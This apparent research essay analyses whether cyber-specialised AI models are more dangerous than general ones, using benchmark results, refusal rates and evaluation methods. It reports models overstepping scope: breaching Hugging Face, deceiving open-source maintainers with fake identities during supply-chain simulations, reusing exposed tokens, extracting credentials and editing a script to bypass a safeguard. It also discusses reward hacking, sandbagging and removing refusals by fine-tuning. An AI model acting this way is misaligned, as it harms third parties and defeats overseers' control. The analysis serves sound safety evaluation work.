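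Refusals could account for more of the difference. Sol's and Astra's scores come from runs without safeguards, but a model can still refuse tasks with its filters off. If Astra refused 4% of the ExploitGym tasks, the share that GPT-5.4 refused in the original study, its score on the tasks it attempted would be about 44.2%, and the variant's lead would fall from 6.1 points to 4.3. If Astra refused one task in eight, the lead would disappear.

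OpenAI already accounts for refusals in its biology tests by reporting a second score that counts every refusal as a success, which gives an upper limit on the model's ability. On one set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33% as tested and 90.00% after this adjustment. The adjustment is crude, but a similar pair of figures for ExploitGym would show whether refusals could explain the variant's lead.

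A small gain on ExploitGym could also come from using more tokens. OpenAI ran the August tests at each model's highest publicly available reasoning level, which does not give them equal token budgets, and GPT-5.6-Cyber used more tokens than Sol. An attacker or defender who can afford the tokens still benefits from a model that keeps working, but might benefit about as much from running the parent model for longer. OpenAI would need to publish each model's score at several fixed token budgets to show whether this is true.

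### What tests run by the developer can't settle

A developer knows what is in the training data and chooses the test, so the two can easily end up too similar, even if nobody cheats. A team that wants a model to write better exploits will naturally train it on tasks in which the model receives a flaw and has to capture a flag, which is also ExploitGym's format. The model could then improve on ExploitGym partly by learning how such tasks work. This is a particular concern for GPT-5.6-Cyber because OpenAI said it improved on tasks "we directly trained for", and gains on those tasks are the least likely to carry over to other work.

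Several of the tests are also internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can rerun them or check the marking. The variant ranked differently on the two tests that included a written report, and outsiders can't tell how much the results depended on the quality of the writing. To its credit, OpenAI published the two results in which GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than its parent model.

The evidence for GPT-6 Cyber is newer and thinner. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification was limited at launch. Mozilla's severity ratings are an exception, since they come from the people responsible for Firefox. One of its engineers said GPT-6 Cyber had found serious flaws even after several generations of frontier models had helped to harden the browser. This is good evidence that the model is very capable, but it doesn't show whether Astra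 would have found fewer flaws with the same amount of time and equally few refusals.

### What outside testers found

Irregular's FrontierCyber is the best outside measurement of the gain from Sol to Astra. It uses real systems without planted flaws, which makes it harder for a developer to train for the test, even by accident. In September, Irregular ran both models on the same 226 challenges. Sol solved 34 and Astra solved 86.

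| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 15% | 38% |

The difficulty predictions were not very good, since both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The totals are probably more trustworthy than the separate rows. In total, Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, a much larger relative gain than on ExploitGym, where it scored 1.4 times as high.

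Astra also improved most on long tasks. Its average success rate on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage operations, was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. On the shorter Atomic Challenges, both models were already close to the maximum in two of the three categories. In the third, avoiding detection, Sol succeeded 51% of the time and Astra 52%. Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target.

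Tests on AISI's hardened network, Zero Energy, gave a similar result: Astra could complete the attack and Sol could not. Later general training also made the attack cheaper. According to Mathur, AISI put the median cost of a successful run at $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These results show that a new generation of general models can be much better at hacking, but they don't show how a cyber variant would compare.

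Irregular reportedly made that comparison later on a larger set of 288 FrontierCyber challenges, where GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra solved 96. If the results on each challenge were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 11, so this is best read as a tie. Specialised training seems to have added nothing measurable on this test, although it added 6.1 points on ExploitGym.

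The new total can't be compared with September's 86 of 226 because each of Irregular's dated snapshots has its own challenges and scoring rules (Help Net Security, *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key*, 2026). Sol, for example, solved 19 of 197 challenges (about 10%) in Irregular's earlier assessment and 15% in September, while its average on the short vulnerability and exploitation tasks fell from 91% to 85%.

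The tie on FrontierCyber and the gain on ExploitGym could both be right. ExploitGym gives the model a known flaw to exploit, while FrontierCyber usually requires it to work out how a whole system might fail before it can exploit anything. OpenAI's training may have helped mostly with exploiting known flaws. The Firefox results suggest that GPT-6 Cyber is also very good at finding flaws, but Astra may be just as good. Running both models on the same version of Firefox, with equal budgets and refusals counted separately, would test this fairly directly.

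## Is a cyber-specialised model more or less dangerous than a general one?

OpenAI's security training made its recent models only modestly better at hacking. So if a cyber variant is much more dangerous than its parent model, most of the extra danger must come from something other than skill. The variant might refuse fewer requests, be available to different people, or be more likely to attack systems it was told to leave alone. A small specialist model is weaker, but it poses a different risk because anyone may be able to run it.

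### Three views

Some people think narrow AI is safer. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI becomes hardest to control when it combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He wants developers to build powerful tools that don't combine all three. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) similarly describes getting the benefits of advanced AI from many bounded services instead of one general agent. By this argument, a security tool that only reads code and reports flaws can't deceive an employee or plan a campaign, and its developer can test a much larger share of what it does.

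This is a good argument for narrow tools, but most cyber-specialised language models aren't narrow in this sense. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, for example, kept most of the general ability of the Llama model it came from. The argument works better for a whole system, such as a fixed program that shows a model one function at a time and accepts only a verdict. Even then, anyone who has the model's parameters can run it outside that program. Gwern Branwen raised a broader objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), arguing that tools that can act are more useful than tools that only advise, so competition pushes developers towards agents. Security customers do want tested exploits and working patches as well as lists of suspected flaws.

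The opposite view is that specialised models are riskier because their makers deliberately remove some of their restraints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into high refusal rates across frontier models, which gives developers a commercial reason to train refusals away. If a specialised model is also small, attackers can copy it and run it cheaply and unmonitored. OpenAI's access rules partly reflect this concern. Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge* reports that approved defenders can use general models through Daybreak Blue but need a separate tier, Daybreak Red, for the purpose-trained ones.

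A third view is that labelling a variant cyber-specialised matters little. The variant starts with all of its parent's parameters and keeps most of the parent's skill in planning, writing and programming after further training. The parent can already do most of the hacking that the variant can. OpenAI's risk ratings fit this view, since each of its last two variants received the same cybersecurity rating as its parent. If this view is right, a rule that covered only models sold for security work would miss GPT-6 Astra.

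The three views conflict less than they seem to, because each is most persuasive about a different source of harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* distinguishes misuse by malicious people from unauthorised action by the model. Model theft also needs separate treatment, because it removes most of the controls a developer relies on.

### Deliberate misuse

The help an attacker gets from a model depends on how often the model complies and how skilled it is, so we can multiply the two, as with the test scores. OpenAI's figures allow a crude comparison. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests on advanced attack subjects, while its parent, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%. GPT-5.6-Cyber's ExploitGym score was only 1.06 times as high as Sol's. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 67, almost all of which comes from the difference in response rates. If these figures applied to real attackers, Sol would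 need about 67 times as many malicious users as GPT-5.6-Cyber to do as much damage.

Real attackers don't have to ask plainly, however. OpenAI also tested its models on adversarial prompts, which other models had written to get past refusals. Without filters, Sol refused 59.0% of the cybersecurity prompts, so it gave unsafe help on about 41%. Using 41% instead of 1.5% reduces the variant's advantage to an attacker from 67 times to about 2.5 times. The true advantage is probably between the two, since the prompts were designed to beat earlier models and the public version of Sol also has filters.

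Astra refused 91.5% of the same prompts. As general models are trained to refuse more reliably, a permissive variant becomes relatively more valuable to an attacker, even if the variant itself hasn't changed. A cyber variant that reaches the wrong people therefore poses a greater misuse risk than a general model, though a general model may still do more total harm if far more people can use it.

Small specialist models have low skill but almost no barriers to use. An attacker could run many copies to look for common mistakes in thousands of neglected systems, where a low success rate is good enough. There is little evidence that these models could break into a hardened system.

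### Theft and leaks

A thief who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters and train away many of its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. This removes most of the difference between a cyber variant and its parent, because the variant's main advantage is that it refuses fewer requests. Stealing the variant would save some work, but a stolen copy of Astra would be nearly as dangerous as a stolen copy of GPT-6 Cyber.

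OpenAI seems to treat Astra, its general model, as a target for theft. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of Astra's checkpoints among its precautions, and the company applied them even to internal use. A variant made from Astra would be one more valuable file that needs the same protection.

A small specialist model is much easier to steal and run than a large general one. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Theft is a concern when the model is private and a company has trained it intensively on exploit tasks, since a thief could use it without a data centre. How much that would matter depends on how capable such a small model can get.

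### What an attack needs besides exploits

Breaking into an organisation involves much more than exploiting software. In Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, the Astra models started with network access but no login details for the company's systems. Help Net Security reports that they used protocol analysis, cryptography and knowledge of operating-system internals, and combined what they learned on different machines. The task required broad technical knowledge and the ability to change plans.

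Some attacks also need deception. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker puts malicious code into software that the target uses. AISI ran a simulation to test whether Astra would do this. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the model creating fake identities to deceive developers and using fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in related tests, the model submitted legitimate contributions to win trust before trying to add malicious code.

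An exploit benchmark measures none of this. A cyber variant could match its parent on such a benchmark and still be worse at deception, perhaps because security training had made its writing terser. It could also be just as good at deception, which seems more likely given how much the two models share. We don't know which is true, because AISI's reported results cover only general models.

The strongest argument that narrow models are less dangerous is that a small specialist that can find flaws but can't plan or persuade lacks much of what a serious attack needs. But an attacker can supply the missing skills personally or by connecting the specialist to an open-weight general model. The risk therefore depends on the range of skills in the whole system, including those of the people using it.

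### General models have already attacked the wrong targets

A scope violation, in which an agent acts on systems without authorisation, can happen without a malicious user. The best-known case is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer cyber requests. Shivam reports that the models found vulnerabilities, gained internet access and got into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for solutions to ExploitGym. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved.

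This counts against the view that only specialised models need close supervision. It also partly supports the view that permissiveness is dangerous, since OpenAI had reduced refusals for the test.

Outside evaluators had similar trouble that month, and OpenAI (2026) describes two incidents. In one, the evaluator Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but had misconfigured the test so that they did. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, apparently believing it was part of the exercise. The model was mistaken about the boundary of the test, and a model with better intentions could have made the same mistake.

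The other incident, at AISI, is harder to excuse. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It named the networks they could attack but didn't specify how they could use the internet. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts. Two involved Sol, which among other things reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to help its attack along. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. AISI still considered it the clearest example it had seen of autonomy and deception risks appearing in the real world without specific prompting.

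The models named in these incidents were general ones. That doesn't show that general models violate scope more often, because evaluators test them far more and had switched off some of their safeguards. To compare the rates, we need tests that give both kinds of model the same opportunity and incentive to violate scope.

### OpenAI's honeypot test

OpenAI built such a test after the Hugging Face breach. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a second flag in the infrastructure around the task, outside the assigned target. Reaching this honeypot took roughly as much work as solving one of the easier ExploitGym problems. A well-behaved model should leave it alone, however often it fails at the assigned problem. OpenAI ran the test without its cyber safeguards.

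OpenAI has reported several figures, which count slightly different things:

| Source of the figure | Model | Share of runs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra launch announcement | GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | Going beyond the authorised target |
| Original system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | Substantial attacks on the honeypot |
| Updated system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6% | Attempts to exploit the honeypot |
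| Updated system card | GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0% | Successful exploits of the honeypot |
| Later comparison | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | Exploits of off-limits services |
| Later comparison | GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | Exploits of off-limits services |

Astra's rate was 0% throughout.

The 48% figure comes from the same kind of test as the others. In its announcement, OpenAI described the test only as an evaluation "informed by the Hugging Face incident", but noze notes that the company labels it "ExploitGym honeypot" in its tables. Sol has three different rates, so the settings or scoring must have differed somewhat. The system card's figures are for the highest reasoning effort, and OpenAI slightly updated the test in September.

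It is much less clear that Sol's figures can be compared with the 5.51% for its cyber variant. If they can, specialising cut successful attacks on the honeypot by about nine-tenths. The variant's rate may be lower because OpenAI trained it to respect scope, but OpenAI may also have tested it on different problems or left more safeguards on. The choice of problems matters because a model that can solve the assigned problem has less need to cheat. Rates also varied widely among general models of the same generation. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is cheaper than Sol, exploited the honeypot in only 9.9% of runs.

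The results don't suggest that specialising made GPT-5.6 more likely to violate scope. Model generation seems to have mattered more than specialisation, since the newer Astra and GPT-6 Cyber both almost never touched the honeypot. A rate of 0.07% is one run in about 1,400, so the difference between GPT-6 Cyber and Astra could easily be a single run.

Astra's zero is probably the more informative result. OpenAI said that it had penalised cheating in Astra's training generally but had not built training tasks to target this test. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation that mimicked the Hugging Face incident, so its low score may partly reflect practice on something very similar. That is still useful for preventing another such breach, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar opportunities to misbehave.

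OpenAI acknowledges that even Astra's result covers only two planted services in unusually hard competition tasks. Astra also didn't consistently respect limits in another OpenAI test, where models met a barrier such as an access error during ordinary office work. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for its predecessor, Sol.

### The supply-chain simulation

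AISI's simulation produced the opposite ranking. Help Net Security reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI's own summary was that Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. The percentages would fit 14 and 3 completed attacks in 48 runs each. Even with samples that small, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap between Astra and Sol.

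AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber filters off. It then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. Clear instructions can help, though. In earlier AISI simulations, Astra pursued out-of-scope attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they prohibited it, according to Gooding.

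Astra often requested permission first, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. Requesting permission is an improvement only if the model waits for an answer from somebody with the authority to give one.

A difference in skill might partly reconcile this with the honeypot result. A completed attack requires both a willingness to go out of scope and the ability to succeed, so Sol might have started many attacks that it couldn't finish. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate too. It's also possible that OpenAI's training taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone but didn't teach it to treat strangers'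 software projects with the same care.

Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected that the environment was fake. In AISI's simulations, other models generated the responses to Astra's tool calls, and Astra sometimes noticed errors in them. AISI regards this as the main limitation of its results. Recognising a test could make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is. In separate tests, Apollo Research found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in about half of samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

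### A lower rate can still mean more harm

The harm from scope violations depends on how often a model acts, what share of its actions go out of scope, and how much damage those actions do. A model that goes out of scope less often can therefore be more dangerous if it is much more capable or if people give it more work.

Gooding reports that in OpenAI's simulation of its own employees' programming tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it changed a deployment script to get around a safeguard. If Astra did twice as much work as Sol, it would receive almost as many flags, and its better hacking skills could make some of the misbehaviour worse. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, whose targets include software runtimes and the proxies that control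 outgoing traffic, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against one.

Anthropic made the same point about Claude Mythos Preview, which it called both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object that this analogy suggests everyone at risk chose to go climbing, and they compare the public to passengers on a plane instead. Their objection seems right for supply-chain attacks, where a volunteer who maintains free software may have to deal with an agent that someone else started.

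Verma and Tkeshelashvili want policymakers to judge Mythos Preview by what it might do when it has a hard goal and weak constraints, as well as by what criminals might ask of it. They point to earlier versions of the model that escaped a restricted environment or searched for credentials. By this standard, a general model deserves at least as much scrutiny as a cyber variant. People use general models for more kinds of work, often with access to email, code and company accounts. An agent doing routine programming may also have less supervision than one a security team has set to attack something.

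### Can training on security work cause wider misbehaviour?

Specialising could also make a model dangerous through side effects of the training. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on one narrow bad behaviour can change how it behaves on unrelated subjects.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code containing a security flaw without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised the idea of AI enslaving humans, and others gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a wider set of questions chosen in advance, and the effect was weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model.

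The control experiments matter most for security training. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and a model trained on the same insecure code almost never did if the user in the training examples had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer-security class. So the insecure code alone didn't cause the misalignment. A plausible explanation is that a malicious assistant would quietly give bad code to a trusting user, and the model learned to act like such an assistant more generally.

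Later work made the result look robust but also easier to manage. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Some of these models had as few as half a billion parameters, so small specialist models can be affected too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that patterns inside models controlled the behaviour, including one associated with a "toxic persona". It also reports that fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored it.

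Most security training resembles the control experiments more than the harmful one. The training examples can make clear that the user owns the system or has permission to test it, and the model openly does what the user asked. Developers can also mix in general examples and test the finished model on unrelated questions. So there is no good reason to expect a well-run programme to produce a broadly malicious model, though a careless programme that trained on criminals' conversations might.

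Reinforcement learning is a more realistic worry, because a model can learn to cheat to get a reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where those cheats worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in other tests and sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

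Exploit training is especially prone to this problem. If a checker rewards any correct flag, a model that steals the flag from the surrounding infrastructure gets the same reward as one that attacks the assigned target, so the training encourages scope violations. General models face the same risk if their training includes such tasks, as Sol's may have. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI says it has worked to reduce this tendency in GPT-6 Cyber.

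Telling the model that everything is permitted might create a different problem. In its system card, OpenAI attributes much of the misbehaviour it saw in programming work to models being too eager to finish and interpreting their permissions too broadly. A security model that was always allowed to attack during training might learn to assume it has permission when nobody has given it. Developers could reduce this risk by including training tasks where the model should stop because the only remaining route is out of scope.

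## Should evaluators test a model as released or after further training?

Training a model for cybersecurity work can change both its skill and its behaviour, so tests of a general model may be a poor guide to a cyber variant built from it. Which version evaluators should test depends on who will be able to change the model. Customers who can only send prompts have to use the model as released, but the developer and anyone who downloads or steals the parameters can train it further.

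### Why a score is a lower bound

A model may fail a test simply because it had a confusing prompt, no debugger or too little time. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what it can do, unless it cheated or had already seen the answers, either of which can make the score too high.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well with the prompt it gets, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the skill. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary isn't. One reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that a model possesses a capability, but showing that a model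 lacks one is much harder, because nobody may have tried the right prompt.

Evaluators can raise a model's score in several ways. A better prompt can explain what counts as success. Tools let the model do things it can't do in text alone, such as inspecting a running program's memory. More computing time allows longer attempts, or more of them. Fine-tuning can do the most because it changes the model itself. It can remove refusals, improve working habits or teach the model something new.

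The number of attempts matters more than it might seem. Evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A model that succeeds in 3 of 12 attempts has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@5 of about 84%. Both numbers describe the same model.

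### What an attacker can gain for $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a very small budget. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, to attempt capture-the-flag tasks from a high-school competition. The imagined attacker had less than $36 of computing time (eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip) and no help from experts or stronger models.

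The unimproved agent solved 58% of the test tasks per attempt. The team then tried five changes:

- letting the agent attempt each task several times;
- giving it more rounds of action per attempt, although it often got stuck repeating one command;
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after each failure;
- fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow.

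At best, the model solved over 81% of tasks within the budget, a relative improvement of more than 40% over the baseline. Rewriting the prompt helped most. Surprisingly, fine-tuning on only 33 examples also helped.

The headline gain compares one attempt by the original agent with several attempts by the improved one, which is fair if the attacker can retry. Someone studying a downloaded program can start again as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues call these non-stateful and stateful environments, and the gains were larger in the non-stateful ones. The test set had only 36 tasks, so each task was worth nearly three percentage points.

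They recommended that evaluators keep increasing the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. Developers have since moved some way towards this. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plotted scores across different levels of reasoning effort instead of reporting single scores, and ran ExploitGym with both two-hour and six-hour limits. These curves measure what more computing time adds, but not what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning.

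### Can fine-tuning recover hidden skill?

A model may do worse in a test than it could, because of its training or, in theory, because it is trying to mislead the evaluator. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Fine-tuning might reveal the missing skill, but an evaluator normally can't know how much there was to reveal.

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by deliberately hiding a model's skills. They trained it to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming task, for instance, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor answers of one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, and could compare the result with the model's performance with the password.

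For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the rest.

The quality of the example solutions mattered. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model surpassed that model but often stayed well below its hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues saw this as a weakness in Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude. Evaluators of a very strong hacking model could face the same problem, since they may have no one who can write better solutions than the model can.

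Reinforcement learning often worked without any good examples, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. It worked less well in mathematics, where the weak model was very bad.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other. One team made five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, some of which underperformed unless they saw a password. The other team had to identify which versions those were. It classified only one of the five correctly using transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internal activity, and two when it could also fine-tune the models.

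Fine-tuning was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. Neither training the models to stop refusing nor training them on other tasks worked. For hacking tests, this suggests that evaluators concerned about exploits should fine-tune the model on exploit tasks, because a model trained only to refuse less could still underperform.

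Researchers have since tried to avoid retraining. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal activity while it runs, and reports that the method recovers hidden skill as well as fine-tuning does. The method needs an honest version of the model for comparison, which evaluators of a real model may not have. Detection also remains hard. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors based on internal activity work differently from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception.

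These experiments are encouraging about fine-tuning, but the researchers made the locks, which were fairly simple. Skill hidden for other reasons could be harder to recover. The tasks also had clear answers and were much shorter than an attack on a network.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight general model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning and assumes an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time who could retrain the model but not build one like it from scratch.

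The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate mistakes. For hacking, they trained it with a terminal and a browser on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

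On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the model fine-tuned on biology beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The improvement came partly from removing refusals and partly from greater skill. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

The hacking training achieved very little. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every version scored 0% without hints, as did OpenAI's stronger closed model, o3. The team also tried training on a stronger model's successful attempts and having the model choose between several possible next actions. None of these methods added more than four points.

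Wallace and colleagues give convincing reasons for the difference. The ordinary model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing didn't help much because the fine-tuned model didn't use it 74% of the time. Most failures came from poor general working habits, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools or abandoning a good approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on that kind of work, so training it on another 264 challenges made little difference.

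According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model fell below High in both subjects. OpenAI then published the model.

Security training can add more than this result suggests. Ten months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber clearly beat its parent, GPT-5.5, on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 could already work on a problem for hours, so security training probably had more to build on. The 2025 training set was also small and, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, contained no real zero-days. Their result applied to one model, so evaluators need to repeat the experiment as general models improve.

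Wallace and colleagues also warned that small open models might eventually reach High. In July 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family, High for cybersecurity. An open-weight model as strong as Luna would reach that threshold without any fine-tuning.

### Did the training create the skill?

If a model hacks better after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it new skills or brought out skills it already had. Password-locked models are trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. They are useful for studying this question because their makers know the skill was there before fine-tuning. With an ordinary model, evaluators have to infer whether it was.

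The amount of training is one clue to whether a model learned a new skill or already had it. A single example can show a model what kind of answer to give but can't teach it to write exploits, so if one example produces a large improvement, the model must already have had nearly all the skill. Slow improvement over thousands of tasks is more consistent with learning, though the model could also be gradually becoming more reliable at something it could already do.

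Evaluators can also give the parent model many more attempts. If it solves a task once in 200 attempts and the variant solves it half the time, the training has made an existing skill more dependable. If the parent fails thousands of times and the variant succeeds on its first attempt, the training has probably added a new one. This explains why, in the $36 study, the longer of two rounds of fine-tuning gave the best single-attempt score on the practice tasks but left the model gaining less from extra attempts. The model had apparently learned to repeat what worked, so its solutions had become less varied.

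Checking whether the gain transfers to other targets also helps show what the training changed. A model trained only on browser flaws that improves just as much on operating-system kernels has probably learned better general methods or to persist longer, while one that improves only on browsers may have learned facts about browsers.

Often there won't be a clear answer. Training that only makes each step more reliable can give a model a practical ability it had hardly ever shown before, as in the ten-step exploit discussed earlier. It is more useful to ask how many examples and how much computing time and expertise the improvement requires, because those requirements determine who could reproduce it.

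Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or creates it matters most for a model that people can only prompt. A customer may stumble on a prompt that brings out existing skill, but can't add skill that requires training. Someone who has the model's parameters can do both, so evaluators should test a fine-tuned version of an open-weight release even if they are sure that the fine-tuning creates the skill.

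### What to test, and when

When a developer has deliberately trained a model for a capability, evaluators can start by testing that capability. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, that meant testing its ability to find zero-days and chain exploits, ideally on software that its training hadn't covered. Testing only those skills would miss side effects, such as the variant's shorter vulnerability reports. Security training could also affect whether a model cheats, respects limits or refuses unrelated harmful requests. Evaluators need to run the same tests on the parent model to tell which problems are new.

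An emergent hacking capability gives evaluators no obvious starting point for testing. A developer that intends only to improve a model's programming also has to test how well the model finds and exploits flaws, moves through a network and deceives people. The developer has to repeat these tests during training, because two checkpoints with the same name can differ a great deal.

Epoch AI found that an early internal checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the April version that Anthropic gave its partners was much better at writing exploits. An evaluator who judged Mythos Preview by the early checkpoint, which was an ordinary step forward, would have underestimated the model that partners used.

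AISI's results show how easily evaluators can miss such a change. AISI ran two checkpoints on The Last Ones, which completed 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 attempts. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance would still produce a gain at least that large about 19% of the time. AISI would need roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint to reliably distinguish true success rates of 30% and 60%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, so testing one checkpoint could take four billion.

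Developers can limit costs by running cheap tests often and expensive ones rarely. The cheap tests should count completed steps of an attack as well as completed attacks. Developers should run the full set of tests when scores on the cheap ones jump sharply and when training ends. Each published score should identify the checkpoint tested, so that nobody applies an old result to a new model.

GPT-6 Astra shows why waiting to test the finished model would be too late. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, reports that evaluations over the previous few days had shown large advances. OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't meet stricter security requirements. It began releasing Astra four weeks later. If OpenAI had tested only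 the release version, its staff would have spent those weeks using a potentially Critical model under weaker controls.

### How safety frameworks treat variants

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, while one rated Critical also needs them during development. If a developer rates a cyber variant only after finishing it, and the variant turns out to be Critical, it is too late to apply the safeguards required during development.

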